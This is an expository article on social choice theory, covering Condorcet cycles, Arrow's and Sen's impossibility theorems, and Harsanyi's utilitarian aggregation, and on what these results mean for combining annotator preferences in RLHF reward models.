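# Combining human preferences into one value function: methods of collective choice and their limits

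## Preferences, utilities and rules for combining them

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences, votes or judgments into a collective decision. The Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it in eighteenth-century France with rival methods of counting votes, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave the field its modern form in 1951. Its results are relevant to elections, the choice between economic policies and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Developers train language models on the judgments of many people, who often disagree about which of two answers is better.

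All of these settings raise the question of whether one function can express what a group wants when its members want different things. This value function would give each option a number, and the group would prefer the option with the higher number. Whether such a function exists depends partly on how much information individual preferences contain and partly on the rule that combines them.

### Individual preferences

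Someone who prefers A to B judges A to be the better choice. Theorists usually assume that a person's preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitive means that if the person likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C. Preferences that meet both conditions form a preference ordering, a ranking from best to worst that may contain ties.

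Both assumptions can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. A well-known defence of transitivity is that someone who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A, ending up with A again but less money.

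Utility is a number that represents an option's place in the ordering. Ordinal utility records only the order, so any numbers will do as long as better options get higher ones. This makes averages of ordinal utilities meaningless. For example, if one pair of options has utilities 2 and 4 and another has 0 and 5, the first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 preserves the order but raises the second pair's average to 5, which is now the higher one. Cardinal utility also records the size of the gaps between options, which requires more information than the order.

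Choices between lotteries can show how strongly someone prefers one option to another, an idea that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944. For example, someone who likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam could choose between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes. If they are indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok's utility is then 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. The end points are arbitrary, but the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same whichever are chosen. The method assumes that people value a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their chances.

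Even this richer scale describes only one person's preferences. Two people could rank the three cities the same way and both settle at 3/4, even though Cardiff would delight one of them and be only the least bad option for the other. An interpersonal comparison, the judgment that one person gains more from an option than another person loses, therefore needs a further assumption. Arrow thought that adding up different people's utilities made no sense, and he built his theory on orderings alone.

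### From many orderings to one

A preference profile is the list of each person's preferences. A social welfare function is a rule that turns a profile into one ranking of the options for the whole group. Other rules only pick a winner, which is all that an election for mayor requires. A group ranking always identifies a winner, or a tie for first place, but the winner alone does not determine how the group ranks the other options.

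For a finite set of options, a value function can represent a set of preferences exactly when those preferences are complete and transitive. This applies to groups as well as individuals, and a group's preferences can fail to meet these conditions even when every member's preferences meet them. Condorcet published the standard example in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives its smallest form, with three people and three options.

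| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These 2-to-1 majorities form a loop called a Condorcet cycle. Each of the six possible rankings of the options contradicts at least one of these majorities. A value function that matched all three would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which is impossible. The group also has no Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a one-to-one majority vote, because for each option, two of the three people prefer the same alternative.

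If every possible profile of preferences were equally likely, cycles would become more likely as the number of voters and options grew. But even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. So the example proves that majority voting cannot guarantee a group ordering, but not that real groups usually lack one.

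Many other rules always produce a ranking (ties aside), but their rankings can differ. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example with 23 voters: 4 rank the options ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA.

- Borda's rule awards two points for a first place and one for a second. C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins.
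- Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C with 6, and passes those ballots to the voters' next choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs starts from the majority contests, which here form a cycle, and discards the narrowest result, A's 12 to 11 over B. B wins.

The ballots are identical in all three counts. What "the group wants" depends on the rule, and someone has to choose the rule.

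### How people report what they want

A rule can use only the information that people have given. Elicitation, the way of collecting preferences, takes several forms, and each loses something.

| Form | What a person provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Single vote | One favourite | Everything below the favourite |
| Approval | The set of acceptable options | The order within that set and outside it |
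| Paired comparison | The better of two options | How much better it is, and all the options not on show |
| Ranking | An order of some or all options | The size of the gaps |
| Rating | A number for each option, such as 1 to 5 | Whether one person's 4 means the same as another's |
| Free text | Views and reasons in the person's own words | A common scale; someone must interpret the words |

Information lost when preferences are collected can change the result. Suppose 34 percent of voters rank three candidates XYZ from best to worst, 33 percent rank them YZX and 33 percent ZYX. If voters name only their favourite, X wins, although 66 percent rank X last and Y would beat either rival head to head.

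Detailed feedback about preferences is hard for people to give and hard for developers to use. Conitzer and colleagues want a format that people find natural, that is informative about their values, and that developers can use in training. Open comments are natural and informative, but were hard to use in training with the methods of 2024. Asking people to sort responses alphabetically would be easy for them and usable in training, but would reveal nothing about their values.

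The format can also change the answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that psychologists have found some people choose A over B in a direct comparison but then rate B higher. People also choose differently when they read of a 90 percent survival rate rather than 10 percent mortality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other influences on annotators, including fatigue and interface design.

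### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train an AI system on such reports. It starts with a language model already trained to continue text. The model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a human annotator picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any response a single score. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that an annotator prefers one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of 1 means about 73 percent and a gap of 2 about 88 percent. Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for differing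 too much from the original model.

Developers use the method because people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes it good (*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026). The reward model is a value function fitted to comparisons from many people. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) concludes that when annotators truly disagree, fitting the scores is a rule for combining preferences as well as a statistical estimate. Under idealised conditions, it ranks responses just as Borda's rule would. Unlike voters in an election, annotators see only a tiny share of the responses a model could give, so most of the scores are extrapolations.

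### Disagreement as error and as difference

The meaning of a combined score depends on why people disagreed. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) contrasts two views of voting. In the first, some options are objectively better than others, and each vote is a noisy estimate of which ones are better. In the second, people simply have different preferences, and voting aims to find a good compromise between them.

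When a question has a correct answer, a majority vote of a large group can be much more accurate than one person's judgment. Condorcet proved this for juries. If each juror is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority of a three-person jury is right about 65 percent of the time, and the majority of a 101-person jury about 98 percent. The result requires jurors to do better than chance and to judge independently. If they do worse than chance, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong, and if they all follow a few opinion leaders, the majority is little more accurate than those leaders.

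If a correct ranking exists, the three-person cycle is an accident of a small sample, and enough further votes should remove it. If the three orderings are just what three people want, more votes need not remove the cycle, since three million people, a million with each ordering, would produce the same one.

Standard RLHF treats conflicting labels as errors about a common truth. This seems reasonable when one response gets a sum wrong, but it fits less well with the findings of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Diverging Preferences*. They studied two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. Leaving aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, annotators disagreed about the better response in 39 percent of one dataset and 24 percent of the other. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements to look for causes. Length played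 a part in 38 and 44 percent of the sampled cases. In one, the prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed, played a part in only 14 and 24 percent.

This is decent evidence that most disagreement is not error, though the researchers inferred the causes from the text and agreed only moderately when they labelled the same cases. It is weaker evidence that people's values conflict, because much of the disagreement was about length, format and ambiguous prompts.

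Some answers may express no preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Annotators may also be answering different questions, if "helpful" means informative to one and emotionally supportive to another. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. The figure measures how much the verdict depends on who is on the panel, not which verdict was right.

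The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. Asking more people reduces random error but not differences in taste, which the rule will settle in somebody's favour however large the sample. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, accordingly separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. Where people had no stable view to begin with, it is better to rewrite the question or discount the answers.

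### Five positions

Where people really do want different things, there are five main positions on what a group can do about it.

- Arrow's theorem is the basis for the view that no fair group ranking exists, since no rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions for every possible profile.
- Utilitarians think that orderings contain too little information, and would compare people's cardinal utilities and add them up.
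- Defenders of voting keep to rankings and accept a rule that breaks one of Arrow's conditions, usually the one that bars other options from affecting the comparison of two.
- Advocates of deliberation would have people talk before anyone counts, in the hope that discussion brings them to agree, or at least to disagree in a way that majority voting can handle.
- Others would give up the single function, and let different groups have different AI systems or look for principles that people with different values can all accept.

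## The case that no fair group ranking exists

The three-person cycle shows that majority voting can fail to produce a group ranking. Borda's rule and several others always produce one. But as a graduate student, Arrow wrote down a few conditions that a fair rule should meet and proved that no rule can meet them all. The political scientist William Riker and others have since argued that government by "the will of the people" is therefore an illusion.

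### Arrow's theorem

The theorem concerns a finite group of people, at least three options and a social welfare function. Its rankings may contain ties but must be complete and transitive. Arrow's other conditions are these:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a ranking for every possible profile. Three people can rank three options in 2,197 ways if ties count, and the rule must handle all of them.
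- Unanimity: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No dictator: there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever everyone else prefers.

Arrow proved that no social welfare function satisfies all four. Two options cause no trouble, since majority voting then meets every condition.

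Independence is the least obvious of the four, and Borda's rule violates it. In the earlier election with 23 voters, C beat B by 25 points to 24. Suppose the four voters who ranked the options CAB move A to the bottom. B gains four points and wins by 28 to 25, although no voter has changed how they rank B relative to C.

### The proof

A standard proof is based on which groups of people can force a result. A group is decisive for A over B if the overall ranking puts A above B whenever all the group's members do, regardless of what anyone else prefers. The proof shows that any rule that meets the first three conditions must have a dictator.

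The first step is to show that a group with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose the overall ranking puts A above B whenever everyone in a group G prefers A and everyone else prefers B. Now add a third option, C. Suppose G's members rank A first, B second and C third, while everyone else ranks B above both A and C. The overall ranking then puts A above B, by assumption, and B above C, because everyone prefers B to C. By transitivity, it puts A above C. People outside G may rank A and C either way in this example. By independence, the overall ranking of A and C depends only on how people rank those two options, so it must put A above C whenever all of G's members do, which makes G decisive for A over C.

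By a similar argument, G is also decisive for C over B. This time G's members rank C first, A second and B third, and everyone else ranks both C and B above A. Each argument replaces one option in the pair with a new one, and repeating the two arguments proves that G is decisive for every pair in both directions.

The second step shrinks the group. By unanimity, the whole population is decisive. Take any decisive group with at least two members, split it into two parts, and suppose people have these preferences:

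| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part | A | B | C |
| Second part | B | C | A |
| Everyone else | C | A | B |

This is Condorcet's cycle again, with groups in place of individuals. Both parts of the decisive group prefer B to C, so the overall ranking puts B above C. The next step depends on where that ranking places A relative to C.

- If A is above C, the first part has got its way on that pair against everyone else. By the first step, it is decisive for every pair.
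- If A is not above C, then B, which is above C, must also be above A. Only the second part prefers B to A, so the second part is decisive for every pair.

Either way, a smaller group is decisive. The same split can be repeated on that group until one person remains. That person is decisive for every pair and is therefore a dictator.

This argument relies mainly on independence, which turns a result in one carefully chosen profile into a power to decide the group's ranking in every profile.

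### Which condition to give up

Since the conditions are incompatible, anyone who wants a rule has to drop or weaken one of them. Relaxing transitivity gains little. Allan Gibbard showed that if the group's strict preferences have to be transitive but its ties do not, the only rules this adds are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, a fixed set of people gets its way whenever its members agree, and each of them can veto any strict preference of the group.

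Independence is a better condition to reject, because the arguments for it are weak. Arrow gave the example of a candidate who dies after the votes are in. He argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody's preferences change in this example, whereas the condition compares profiles in which they do. The political scientist Gerry Mackie objects that the condition also excludes relevant information. In the 2000 US presidential election, nobody needed to know what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush, but independence also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. A stronger argument for the condition is that rules which violate it tend to reward insincere votes, a link that appears in proofs of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite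 theorem on strategic voting.

The economist Eric Maskin has proposed a weaker version of Arrow's independence condition. It lets the group's ranking of two options depend on how each person ranks them and on how many other options that person places between them. Someone who places five options between A and B probably cares more about the difference than someone who ranks A and B next to each other. Maskin proved that Borda's rule is the only one that meets this condition and Arrow's other conditions, treats all voters and all options alike, and satisfies some milder requirements. Weakening one condition therefore turns Arrow's impossibility result into an argument for a specific rule. The drawback is that the number of options between A and B depends on who drew up the list, so adding near-copies of a third option can widen the gap even if nobody cares more about the difference.

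Unrestricted domain is the other candidate. In 1948 Duncan Black described a common pattern of preferences under which majority voting works. Suppose three bears must agree on the temperature of their porridge. Papa likes it as hot as possible and Mama as cold as possible. Baby likes it warm, and prefers hot to cold. These preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line, each bear has a favourite point on it, and each likes an option less the further it lies from that point on either side. Warm beats hot, warm beats cold, and hot beats cold, each by two votes to one, so the group ranking is warm, hot, cold.

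Black proved that this always works for an odd number of voters. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many favourites on one side as on the other. It beats any colder option because the median voter and everyone with a hotter favourite vote for it, and together they form a majority. The same holds for any hotter option. With an even number of voters, ties can still make the group's ranking intransitive.

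Condorcet's three voters do not have single-peaked preferences. When three options lie on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last, but in Condorcet's example each option is somebody's last choice. Black's result therefore helps when people disagree about one thing, such as how much to spend or how far left to go. It helps less when options differ in several ways at once, as two answers from a language model may differ in length, tone and accuracy. Some advocates of deliberation hope that discussion brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked.

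### Private choices and connected judgments

Amartya Sen published a related impossibility result in 1970 that does not rely on independence. He assumed that at least two people each have a private matter, such as the colour of their own walls, on which their preference should decide the group's ranking. He showed that this mild form of liberalism conflicts with unanimity.

Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, Prude and Lewd. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like it even better if Prude had to.

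| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Whether Prude or nobody reads the book is Prude's business, and Prude prefers that nobody read it, so "nobody" must rank above "Prude". Whether Lewd or nobody reads it is Lewd's business, and Lewd prefers to read it, so "Lewd" must rank above "nobody". But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by unanimity "Prude" must rank above "Lewd". Each option now ranks below another, so the group has no best choice.

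The philosopher Robert Nozick replied that rights are not part of a group ranking. People exercise their rights, and the group then chooses among whatever possibilities are left. On this view Prude declines the book, Lewd reads it, and there is nothing further to rank. This removes the cycle, but both would prefer that Prude read the book instead. The conflict disappears if each cares only about their own reading.

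Combining judgments can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is legally liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant did what it forbade.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant do what it forbade? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
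| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects what follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no rule, majority voting included, can accept every consistent set of individual judgments, treat all people and all propositions alike, and always produce complete and consistent group judgments on connected propositions like these.

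A court can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the premises, which makes this defendant liable, or only on the verdict, which clears the defendant. Both procedures use majority voting, so whoever picks the procedure decides the case. A group that votes on a list of principles faces the same problem, since majorities may support two principles and oppose what they jointly require.

### The theorems applied to AI

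Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's and Sen's theorems to RLHF, treating annotators as voters and stretches of conversation as options. Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can align a model through a democratic process. Sen's theorem leads Mishra to conclude that a model trained democratically on everyone's feedback will always violate some users' private preferences, so one model cannot be aligned with everybody. Mishra recommends that developers disclose the rule they use to combine annotators' judgments, and that they build models for particular groups and tasks.

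The case for disclosure is good, because every rule breaks at least one of Arrow's conditions and users have an interest in knowing which one. The broader conclusions are less secure, because a rule can break one of the conditions without being undemocratic. Standard RLHF, for instance, breaks the independence condition when it works like Borda's rule, but it has no dictator. Meeting the conditions would not make a rule democratic either. As Mishra notes, a rule that gave all the power to two annotators could still satisfy the no-dictator condition.

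Sen's theorem shows that rights and unanimity conflict in some profiles, which is much weaker than showing that every model must fail every user in some respect. Many private preferences also need no group decision. A model can write tersely for one user and at length for another, just as neighbours can paint their walls different colours. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cautions more generally that RLHF differs from voting in ways that affect what the classic theorems mean for RLHF. For example, annotators compare only a few of the possible responses.

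A narrower question is when a reward function can match a group's majority preferences, meaning only that it gives the higher score to whichever of two responses a majority prefers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, such a function exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. The three-person example contains a cycle, so no such function exists for it. Without a cycle, the majority preferences rank the responses from best to worst, and any scores in that order match them.

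Liu and colleagues then calculate how likely cycles are. With three responses, about 6 percent of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. More responses create more chances for a cycle, since ten responses contain 120 sets of three and a hundred contain 161,700. If the number of annotators is fixed at three or more, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

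This result holds under two models of how annotators rank responses. In the first, each annotator independently draws a ranking, with all rankings equally likely. In the second, the Luce model, each response has a weight, and an annotator fills in a ranking from the top, each time picking one of the remaining responses with a probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed bounds as the number of responses grows.

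The theorem of Liu and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. In both of their models of annotators, the annotators differ only by chance. Under the Luce model, the probability that an annotator ranks one response above another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model, so a reward function describes the population perfectly, and the cycles come from asking a small panel. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, a large enough panel would almost certainly produce no cycle. Under the theorem, a single cycle among thousands of responses is also a failure, even if one set of scores matches nearly all the other majority preferences.

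Even without cycles, training may not find the majority ranking. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which response A beats B with about 60 percent of the votes, A beats C with about 60 percent, and B beats C with about 88 percent, so the majority ranking is A, B, C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison puts B first, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

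Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) observe in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a reward model that cannot tell two responses apart must give them the same score, which hides any cycle that depends on the difference. A model that makes finer distinctions loses less information but may expose more cycles that no scores can fit. In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

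Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, make the most sweeping claim, that no single policy for a language model can satisfy every group's moral standards. In their setup, each group finds each action either acceptable or unacceptable in a given context, and a model is universally aligned if it takes only actions that every group accepts. Their stated assumption, that two groups disagree about at least one action, is too weak to support their conclusion. If one group accepts only actions 1 and 2 and another accepts only 2 and 3, they disagree about actions 1 and 3, but a model can satisfy both by taking action 2. The conclusion follows only when no action is acceptable to every group, in which case it is true almost by definition.

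Their second argument is that a compromise can fail everybody. Suppose each group values its own preferred action at 1 and every other action at 0.1, and considers a model aligned if its actions average at least 0.4. A model that divides its choices evenly among three groups' preferred actions gives each group an average of exactly 0.4. With four groups the average falls to 0.325, so no group considers the model aligned. This is a real risk of compromise, but a model doesn't have to divide its choices evenly. Always taking one group's preferred action produces the same total value and satisfies that group. Habib and colleagues also ask for more than Arrow did, since his conditions allow a fair election to leave some voters with a result they dislike.

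### How often majorities cycle

If real preferences rarely produce cycles, majority voting will usually give a clear answer despite Arrow's theorem. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for Condorcet winners in four large sets of ranked ballots.

| Ballots | Number of contests | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
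| Australian elections | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

Only 16 of the 1,936 elections lacked a Condorcet winner. One was the 2022 race for a school board seat in Oakland, California, where Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Another was a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis, where the three margins in the cycle were 15, 73 and 225 votes. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) notes that voters in Minneapolis could not rank all five candidates, and that the cycle might have disappeared if they had been able to.

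The online polls with a Condorcet winner averaged only 33 ballots for nine options. The quarter without one are not all cycles, because small polls produce more ties, which also leave a poll without a Condorcet winner. But Liu and colleagues predict cycles under the same conditions, with few voters and many options. The subject of the vote also seems to matter. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), which includes sports results as well as votes, found an outright Condorcet winner in 86 percent of its cases overall but in only 37 percent of rankings of cities. In a further 28 percent of the city rankings, an option was unbeaten but tied with at least one other.

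These figures make majority voting look slightly better than it is, because an election can have a Condorcet winner and still have a cycle among the other candidates. The majorities then identify a winner but not a full ranking. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports this pattern for a selection of language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

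Xing measured how badly a single set of scores fits votes from the same website. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gaps between scores must add up, so if A is one point ahead of B and B is one point ahead of C, A must be two points ahead of C. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, departures from this pattern accounted for 4.2 percent of the variation in the results, compared with about 2.5 percent expected from chance. The excess is statistically clear, but using one set of scores loses only about 0.0013 bits of information per vote after a correction for noise. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit.

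Both analyses ranked models by combining votes from many people on many prompts. Neither measured cycles among several answers to the same prompt, which is what matters for a reward model. The Arena votes can also be inconsistent without any majority cycle, and mixing different prompts can itself cause the inconsistency.

Replacing human annotators with an AI judge would not remove the problem. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave intransitive verdicts in 10.8 percent of cases. These verdicts came from a single judge, so the inconsistencies are errors rather than a conflict between people.

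### What rankings leave out

Even a clear majority ranking can seem unfair. Suppose two people slightly prefer A to B, while a third would suffer badly if the group chose A. Their rankings would be the same if the first two cared greatly and the third hardly at all, so a rule that uses only rankings must treat both cases alike. Arrow's theorem applies to rules of this kind, so it does not rule out a fair group ranking based on more information about the members.

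Sen proved in 1970 that collecting cardinal utilities instead of rankings does not by itself avoid Arrow's theorem. If nobody can compare one person's utilities with another's, each person's scale is arbitrary, and the group ranking must stay the same when anyone stretches or shifts their own scale. Suppose someone gives A a utility of 3 and B a utility of 1. Halving the numbers and adding 8.5 turns them into 10 and 9, which describe the same preferences. A stretch and shift can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. So if the group's ranking of A and B may depend only on people's utilities for A and B, it can depend only on which of the two each person prefers. The rule then uses no more information than individual rankings provide, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

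One way out is to score each person's worst option 0 and their best 1 before adding up the scores. But a person's score for A then depends on what else is on the list, so this method violates independence, as Borda's rule does. The other way out is to make the comparison that Arrow rejected, by judging that the third person's loss is greater than the gains of the other two. Utilitarians need such comparisons to add up utilities, and Harsanyi's theorem is the best-known argument that a group should add them.

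## The case for adding up utilities

Utilitarians hold that the best option is the one with the greatest total well-being. In 1789, Jeremy Bentham proposed adding up an act's good and bad effects on each person, but neither he nor John Stuart Mill explained why a group should add rather than, say, give extra weight to the worst off. The economist John Harsanyi supplied an argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He proved that a group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities if it meets a few conditions on choices between lotteries.

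### Harsanyi's theorem

A lottery here means any option with an uncertain result. The theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. This is a weak form of the unanimity condition.

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. Its axioms include completeness, transitivity and continuity. Continuity rules out infinitely strong preferences: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

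The fourth axiom is lottery independence. If A is better than B, then a 50 percent chance of A is better than a 50 percent chance of B, as long as the other 50 percent leads to the same result in both cases. The same holds for any other probability above zero. This axiom is unrelated to Arrow's independence condition, which is about other options on the list. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms values a lottery at its average utility, as the earlier example of the three holiday cities assumed.

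Harsanyi concluded that the group's utility for any option is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The three premises alone allow zero or negative weights. All the weights are positive if the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one member prefers it and no member prefers the other.

### A proof for two people

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves the theorem with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each gives a banana a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. Ann's utility for an apple is *a*, and Bob's utility for a strawberry is *s*. The group's utility is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. The aim is to find the group's utility for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

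Consider two lotteries that depend on the toss of a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob | Coconut for Ann, coconut for Bob |
| Second lottery | Apple for Ann, coconut for Bob | Coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob |

In both lotteries, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Ann and Bob are therefore each indifferent between the lotteries, so by the third premise the group is too.

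By the second premise, the group values each lottery at the average of its two outcomes. Two coconuts have a utility of 0, so the group's utility for "apple and strawberry" must equal its utility for "apple and coconut" plus its utility for "coconut and strawberry". The addition in the theorem comes from this step.

The last step is to connect each part of the sum to one person's utility. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a lottery that gives a banana with probability *a* and a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut either way, he is indifferent too, so the group must also be indifferent. Let *w* be the group's utility for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. The lottery is then worth *aw* to the group, and so is Ann's apple. By the same reasoning, Bob's strawberry is worth *sv*, where *v* is the group's utility for giving Bob a banana and Ann a coconut. The group's utility for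 the apple and the strawberry together is therefore *aw* + *sv*, a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's.

In the proof, expected utility theory for individuals provides the numbers *a* and *s*. Expected utility theory for the group lets us split a lottery into parts and average their values. The third premise ties the group's judgments to its members' and stops the group from caring whether people win and lose together or at each other's expense.

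The proof also assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur with any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi relied on this assumption from the start but stated it only in 1992, according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk. Other proofs don't need the assumption, but without it more than one set of weights may fit.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi's second argument starts from the idea that a moral judgment is one a person would make without knowing who they are. He considers an observer who has an equal chance of becoming each member of the group and taking on that member's tastes. For this observer, each option is a fair lottery over the members' lives, so if the observer satisfies expected utility theory, they value the option at the members' average utility.

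The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but concluded that people behind this "veil of ignorance" would choose the option that is best for the worst-off person. Harsanyi's observer instead weights every position, including the worst-off, by its probability. This follows the standard theory of rational choice, but it requires the observer to judge whether being Ann with an apple is better than being Bob with a strawberry. Two observers might disagree about that and so calculate different averages.

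### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not determine the weights, and different weights can change the result. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cem must choose between X and Y.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 4 |
| Cem | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |
| Total if each person's scale runs from 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 |

X wins on the original numbers and Y wins on the rescaled ones, although nobody's preferences have changed. Rescaling is equivalent to weighting Ann's utility by 1/10 and each of the others' by 1/4. Both sets of weights are positive, so both are consistent with Harsanyi's premises.

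Equal weights are meaningful only once the three scales are in the same units. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, points out that the requirement to treat people alike can't be stated using a single preference profile, because it concerns what the group would do if Ann had Bob's utilities and Bob had Ann's, which is a different profile. Mongin therefore proved a version of the theorem that covers all profiles, with the same weights in each. Adding the condition that swapping people's utilities makes no difference then produces equal weights. But equal weights are fair only if the utilities were on a common scale to begin with.

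Harsanyi thought that a group that satisfies the premises acts as if it compared people's gains and losses, much as a rational gambler acts as if they assigned probabilities. The philosopher John Broome replied that the premises already include such comparisons. A group with a complete ranking must rank options that are better for Ann and worse for Bob, and this requires judging, in effect, whose interests matter more in that case. Mongin largely agrees, but adds that the theorem still derives a specific way of comparing people from the bare possibility of comparing them. So the theorem is a good argument for adding, but it doesn't help a group that doesn't know how to compare Ann's 10 with Bob's 4.

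### Putting everyone on the same scale

The first way around Sen's 1970 result is to add up scores that run from 0 to 1 for each person. This also fixes the weights, and economists call it relative utilitarianism. It resembles range voting, in which voters give each candidate a score between 0 and 1 and the highest total wins.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed in *Relative Utilitarianism* that this is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's axioms when people have preferences over lotteries. They mainly weaken Arrow's independence condition, which prevents the group from responding to how strongly people feel. They argue that the original condition must be dropped if comparisons between people are to be based on their preferences alone. Evidence that Ann prefers X to Y more strongly than Bob prefers Y to X can only come from how each of them compares X and Y with other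 options.

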